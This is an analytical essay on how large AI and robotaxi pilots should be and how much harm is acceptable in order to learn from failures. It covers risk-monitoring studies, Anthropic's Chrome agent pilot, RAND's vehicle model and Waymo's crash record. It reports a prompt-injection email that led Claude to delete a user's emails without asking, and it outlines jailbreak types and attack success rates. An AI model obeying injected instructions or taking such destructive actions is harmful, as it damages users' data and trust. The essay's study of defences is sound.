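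This test takes few resources and checks whether an update has changed a known kind of behaviour. It doesn't measure the effect on users, and it requires a score for that behaviour. OpenAI could have used such a test to detect the change in GPT-4o only if it had first decided to measure sycophancy.

Expert labels are often too expensive to collect for every output. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed by having an AI model label most of the answers. The method uses a small set of true labels to estimate the labeling model's average error and correct for it. In the experiment, a language model answered questions that became harder after step 200, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. With one true label and 15 AI labels at each step, the alarm came at about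 step 500, when the system had given about 3,500 answers since passing the limit. With the true labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. A more accurate labeling model shortened the delay further. False alarms stayed below the target rate.

Another approach is to stop individual conversations as they become harmful. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, had a second model score each conversation for safety as it developed and raised an alarm when the score fell below a threshold. They point out that the quality of the scores limits how well such a monitor can work. When the second model had been specially trained for the task, the monitor caught nearly all the harmful replies. With a general safety model, it caught fewer than 80 per cent of the unsafe conversations in a collection of deliberate attacks.

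All three studies used test questions or recorded conversations, so they don't show how well these methods count harm in a live product. The methods also can't correct a bad measure. A confidence sequence for GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings would have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the update, but it wouldn't have measured harm.

### Which harms can be counted in time

Whether a developer can rely on a running count depends on who notices the harm and when:

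| Harm | How the developer finds out | Is the count likely to be in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted files or broken code | The user complains, often in the same conversation | Usually |
| A reply that breaks a written rule | An automatic grader reads it | Yes, except for replies that the grader misjudges |
| Unauthorized actions by an agent | A monitor or an outsider notices | Sometimes within minutes, sometimes after months |
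| A growing delusion or dependence | The user may be satisfied and never complain | Rarely |
| Fraud or impersonation | The victim is often not a user | Rarely |
| A death | Relatives or lawyers contact the company | Seldom, since this can take months |

For harms that the developer can count in time, the first release should be small enough that even a pessimistic rate of harm won't use up the budget before reports arrive. If *h* is the highest plausible number of harms per user per day, then

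largest first release = *B*/(*h* × *d*).

With a budget of 10 harms and an *h* of 1 in 10,000, a developer that learns of harm within a day can start with up to 100,000 users. If it takes 30 days, the limit is about 3,300 users, and if it takes six months, about 560. These are upper limits because a release of that size could use up the entire budget before the first report.

Each stage should also last longer than the reporting delay. If a release doubles every day and reports of harm take a week to arrive, it will be 128 times its original size when the first day's reports come in. The developer will have approved seven expansions because it had received no reports, although none could have arrived yet.

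When harms may never be reported, the developer can't count on stopping the release in time, so it has to limit total exposure in advance, using a pessimistic estimate of the harm rate. The objection that the most dangerous problems stay hidden is strongest here. If nobody in a release to 3,300 people reports harm, and people report one harm in five, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 0.45 per cent of them came to harm. Among 100 million users, that could be 450,000 people.

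Asking people directly would help more than waiting for complaints. If the 3,300 users are volunteers who have agreed to regular interviews, and the interviews reveal four out of five harms, the same result lowers the bound to about 0.11 per cent. The interviews would have to continue long enough to catch slow harms such as dependence, and would still miss any harm to people the volunteers deceived.

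## How much safety the collected failures buy

A developer that lets people come to harm in order to collect failure data has to measure that harm and also show that the data prevents harm later. The most direct way would be to train two versions of the system, one with the failures from real use and one without, and compare them on failures that neither has seen. Before-and-after results alone don't show what caused an improvement.

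### Anthropic's browser agent

In August 2025, Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its model read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in a user's browser. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test email disguised as a notice from the user's employer about "mailbox hygiene". Claude followed its instructions and deleted the user's emails without asking.

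Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 per cent of the time with them. Anthropic also tried four kinds of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions in hidden form fields. The safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7 per cent to zero.

Anthropic admitted 1,000 volunteers to the pilot, all subscribers who paid $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). The company argued that its own tests couldn't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the attacks they encounter there, and it planned to train its models and filters on the failures. It also blocked Claude from financial sites and advised users to avoid sites with medical or legal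 information. These precautions were sensible, but they meant the pilot would produce few failures on the sites where a successful attack does the most damage.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called 11.2 per cent "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that users could make good decisions about the risk. The figure comes from deliberate attacks on Claude in autonomous mode, which Anthropic didn't recommend. By default, the extension asked the user before it bought or published anything. But Willison's doubt about users looks well founded, since the paid testers in Anthropic's later coding study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

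The number of people harmed also depends on how often users encounter an attack. Suppose each of the 1,000 users has Claude open 50 pages a day for 90 days, and one page in a million contains an attack. The whole group would encounter four or five attacks, with about a 60 per cent chance that none succeeded. On these invented figures, the pilot is fairly safe but a poor way to learn about attacks. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, could produce more examples in an afternoon. A pilot is probably more useful for learning what people ask the agent to do and which harmless pages the filters flag.

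### Why the test results are hard to compare

In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on the same subscription plan and published a comparison of the pilot's original safeguards with improved ones, using the same test for both. An automated attacker combined techniques known to work and made 100 attempts in each environment. The improved safeguards greatly reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against both models tested, from 7.6 to 1.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model, and from 10.8 to 1.9 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.5.

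An attacker can keep trying, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100.

In August 2026, Anthropic released the extension to all paying users and let Claude act without asking for approval each time. A filter now checks each action against the user's request. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that on an evaluation dating from the pilot, no attack succeeded against the company's newest models, even without additional safeguards. Anthropic retired that evaluation and adopted a harder one, with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers:

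| Model and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded on the new test |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, no additional safeguards | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5, best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5, no additional safeguards | 3.8% |
| Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, current safeguards | 0% |
| Fable 5, current safeguards | 0.3% |

On the new test, the attack success rate fell in nine months from 16.7 per cent, for Opus 4.5 with the November safeguards, to 0.3 per cent or less. Anthropic says the few attacks that still succeeded were of low severity. The earlier figure of 11.2 per cent can't be compared with these results because it comes from an older test with different attacks. Opus 4.5 with the November safeguards scored 1.4 per cent on that older test.

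Other low figures need the same caution. An Anthropic help page gives an attack success rate below 0.08 per cent for Opus 4.8, but the test used a combination of techniques Anthropic already knew. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but that 2 per cent succeeded after 15 attempts in a more general test by Gray Swan.

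The November safeguards seem to have worked well against known attack techniques but offered little protection against better ones. They stopped more than 80 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.5 on the automated test, but about 5 per cent on the new one. Anthropic ran and graded the two tests differently, which may explain part of the gap.

We don't know how much of the later improvement came from the pilot. Anthropic adds each new successful attack to a library used to train later models and safeguards. These attacks come from automated attackers, red-teamers and the monitoring of real use, and Anthropic doesn't report what each source contributed. The results are good evidence that the product became safer, but very weak evidence that exposing 1,000 users made it safer. Anthropic could check this fairly easily by retraining one of its filters without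 the examples from real use and repeating the test.

### How many examples a repair needs

If one example is enough to repair a failure, a developer has little reason to let the same failure happen to a hundred people. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether one example is enough for six types of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. One type hides a harmful request in a code, and another leads up to it over several messages.

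The researchers gave each defence a few successful attacks of each type. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per type, aimed at other harmful requests. The best defence was a filter trained on these imitations and on harmless conversations. With one real example of each type, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same type more than 240-fold. Against altered versions, such as a request in Morse code when the example had used a different code, it cut the rate more than 15-fold. It refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

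Generating more imitations helped the best defence a great deal. Using a more capable model to write them also helped, but usually less. A developer can therefore get much more out of one failure by generating variations on it than by waiting for it to recur. This weakens the case for long pilots, at least for failures that the developer has already seen and can recognize.

The experiment made the task easier than it would be in real use. An automatic judge identified every successful attack afterwards, whereas real users may never report one. The researchers also wrote the altered versions in advance, while a real attacker would study the new filter to find a way round it. Anthropic's 2026 result for its old safeguards comes from a harder test and is much less encouraging. OpenAI's repairs to its long-running model did better, but mainly in replays of known incidents.

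These results are consistent with each other if a few examples of a failure are enough to prevent similar failures but not new kinds. A pilot's value to a developer then depends mostly on how many new kinds of failure it reveals, so twenty failures of different kinds could be worth far more than a thousand of the same kind.

### RAND's argument for releasing imperfect cars

In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND research institute asked how safe driverless cars should be before they go on sale. Their model compared early and late introduction in 500 possible futures for the United States. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all of them, and in most it also saved more in the near term.

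In one scenario, self-driving cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They are about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and account for 80 per cent of all miles after 40 years. By 2070, they have saved about 1.1 million lives. In a second scenario, regulators require nearly perfect cars, which don't go on sale until 2040. People adopt these cars faster, in 30 years rather than 40, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

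The model assumes that cars become safer faster the more they drive, because their software learns from unfamiliar roads and weather. In these two examples, though, learning probably explains only a small part of the difference, and most of the additional lives saved seem to come from replacing human drivers sooner. Early release starts sales 20 years sooner, but nearly perfect cars arrive only about five years sooner, in 2035 instead of 2040. The model is therefore a weaker argument for accepting some harm in order to learn than it first appears.

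The early cars are also safer than human drivers from the first day, so on average releasing them adds no harm for later learning to offset. Letting a flagged output through is different, because withholding it is often safer. RAND's argument applies better to a medical chatbot that already gives safer advice than its users would otherwise get.

Kalra herself didn't think developers should release cars as soon as they were slightly better than people. She warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry and cost more lives than waiting, and she suggested a standard somewhere between slightly better and nearly perfect. (When RAND published the study, her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND says this had no influence on it.)

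### The crash record since 2020

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, opened a robotaxi service in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars covered only 74,000 miles there without a human driver that year, and driverless cars did not go on general sale.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is the best independent evidence on how Waymo's driverless cars have done since. Companies have had to report even trivial scrapes, while people often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read each report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less common, partly because about half of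 the Waymo cars that crashed were empty.

If RAND's assumption is right, the crash rate should fall as the cars drive more. Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, with declines in both Phoenix and San Francisco. But the 2023 figure is based on only 16 crashes, so chance could easily explain the change. Teoh and colleagues conclude only that Waymo is maintaining its level of safety as it expands.

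Waymo's own figures cover more driving and show a similar pattern. Waymo (2023) reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers after about 7 million miles. By June 2026, after 271.3 million miles, Waymo put the reduction at 82 per cent, with 0.67 such crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers. An earlier edition of these figures gave 0.74 against 3.97, a reduction of 81 per cent. Waymo's advantage over human drivers has therefore not visibly grown, despite nearly forty times as much driving.

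Waymo may still have learned from the driving, since it changed how it calculates the human rate and moved into new cities while its software was improving. Training also can't prevent every crash. Nearly half of the remaining crashes with injuries are rear-end collisions, and in the Insurance Institute's sample, the Waymo car was in front in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes.

Still, the record supports releasing a car that is already much safer than human drivers more strongly than it supports releasing a mediocre one so that it can learn. Waymo spent more than ten years on development before opening its service, and its cars were much safer than human drivers before they had driven most of their miles. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance. Waiting for perfection would have been a mistake, as RAND argued, even if Waymo learned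 very little from public driving.

Tesla's robotaxis may be closer to RAND's early cars, or worse. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, which the news site Electrek estimated to be nearly four times the human rate. The comparison is rough because only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and about half of crashes by human drivers go unreported (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). But if the estimate is even approximately right, one company's safe miles do little to make another company's cars safer, and Tesla's passengers and other road users face a risk that only later improvement could justify.

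A repair can also fail after many examples. In October 2025, federal regulators opened an investigation into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations during the school year, including one just after a student crossed in front of the car. The Robot Report says that five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the schools that new software would solve the problem. In December, Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It considered its latest fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026.

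This failure was visible, easy to describe and well documented, so it should have been one of the easier ones to repair. It shows why a developer shouldn't count a failure as repaired until the new version has faced the same situation many times, preferably on a closed road or in simulation. Because the service continued, children were present when each repair was tested in practice.

Kalra's warning about a backlash also proved accurate. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to shut down programmes: Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from Cruise, a rival of Waymo, later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A programme that ends this way may never use much of the failure data it collected.

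### How large a pilot should be

A simple invented model shows how the best size of a pilot depends on the speed of learning. Suppose that a system harms someone in a share *h* of its uses. The developer runs a pilot of *n* uses, retrains the system on the failures and then releases it for another *N* uses. After retraining, the failure rate is

*h*/(1 + *n*/*k*),

where *k* is the number of pilot uses that would halve the rate. The total harm is then

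*hn* + *Nh*/(1 + *n*/*k*).

The first term is the harm during the pilot, and the second is the harm after release. Each additional pilot use adds *h* to the first term and takes *Nh*/(*k*(1 + *n*/*k*)²) off the second. Total harm is least when these two amounts are equal, which happens at

*n* = √(*Nk*) − *k*.

If *N* is 100 million and *k* is 10,000, the best pilot has 1,000,000 − 10,000 = 990,000 uses. A thousand people who each gave an agent ten tasks a day would reach that number in 99 days. If one use in 1,000 does harm at the start, pilots of different sizes have these results:

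| Uses in the pilot | Harms in the pilot | Harms after release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 50,000 | 50,010 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 9,091 | 9,191 |
| 990,000 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,990 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |

The pilot's exact size isn't critical. A pilot half the size of the one that minimizes total harm raises that total by about a quarter but harms half as many people during the pilot. A developer that feels a special responsibility towards its test users could reasonably choose the smaller pilot.

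Slower learning changes the answer considerably. Suppose the developer notices only one failure in a hundred, so that *k* rises to a million. The best pilot now has 9 million uses and harms 9,000 people, and another 10,000 are harmed after release. Once learning is so slow that *k* reaches 100 million, the same as the number of later uses, it is best to run no pilot, because any pilot would do more harm than its lessons could prevent.

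If the developer never uses the data, the failure rate stays at *h*, and a pilot of 990,000 uses adds 990 harms to the 100,000 that follow. If the developer uses the data with probability *p*, the best pilot size is √(*pNk*) − *k*, or 490,000 uses when *p* is 25 per cent. Expected total harm is then about 76,000, nearly all of it from cases where the developer ignores the data. Making sure that someone acts on the failures therefore reduces expected harm much more than adjusting the size of the pilot.

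The same formula covers failures that no amount of pilot data will fix, such as those nobody notices. If these cause half of the harm, *p* is 0.5 and the best pilot has about 697,000 uses, but more than 50,000 people are still harmed after release.

Retraining more often greatly reduces the harm. Suppose *k* is again 10,000 and the developer retrains twice before the main release, first after a pilot of 200,000 uses and then after a second stage of 5 million. About 200 people are harmed in the pilot, 238 in the second stage and 192 in the main release. The total of 630 is less than a third of the harm with the best single pilot. This is a good argument for phased release, provided that each repair works before the next stage begins.

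Safer methods, such as red-teaming and simulations, should come before the pilot. If they reduce failures as much as 990,000 pilot uses would, the failure rate falls to one in 100,000 before any user sees the system. A pilot is still worthwhile on these figures, and its best size rises to 9 million uses because each use is now much safer. That pilot harms only about 90 people, and another 100 are harmed after release. This assumes that testers find the same failures as users. If they don't, the pilot will start with a higher failure rate, and the main reason to run it will be to find the failures that only users encounter.

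The starting failure rate, *h*, doesn't appear in the formula for the best pilot size. The best size is 990,000 uses whether one use in 1,000 wastes an hour or kills someone. Because the model assumes that 100 million uses will follow, a developer can use it to find the pilot that leads to the least harm, but not to decide whether to release the system at all.
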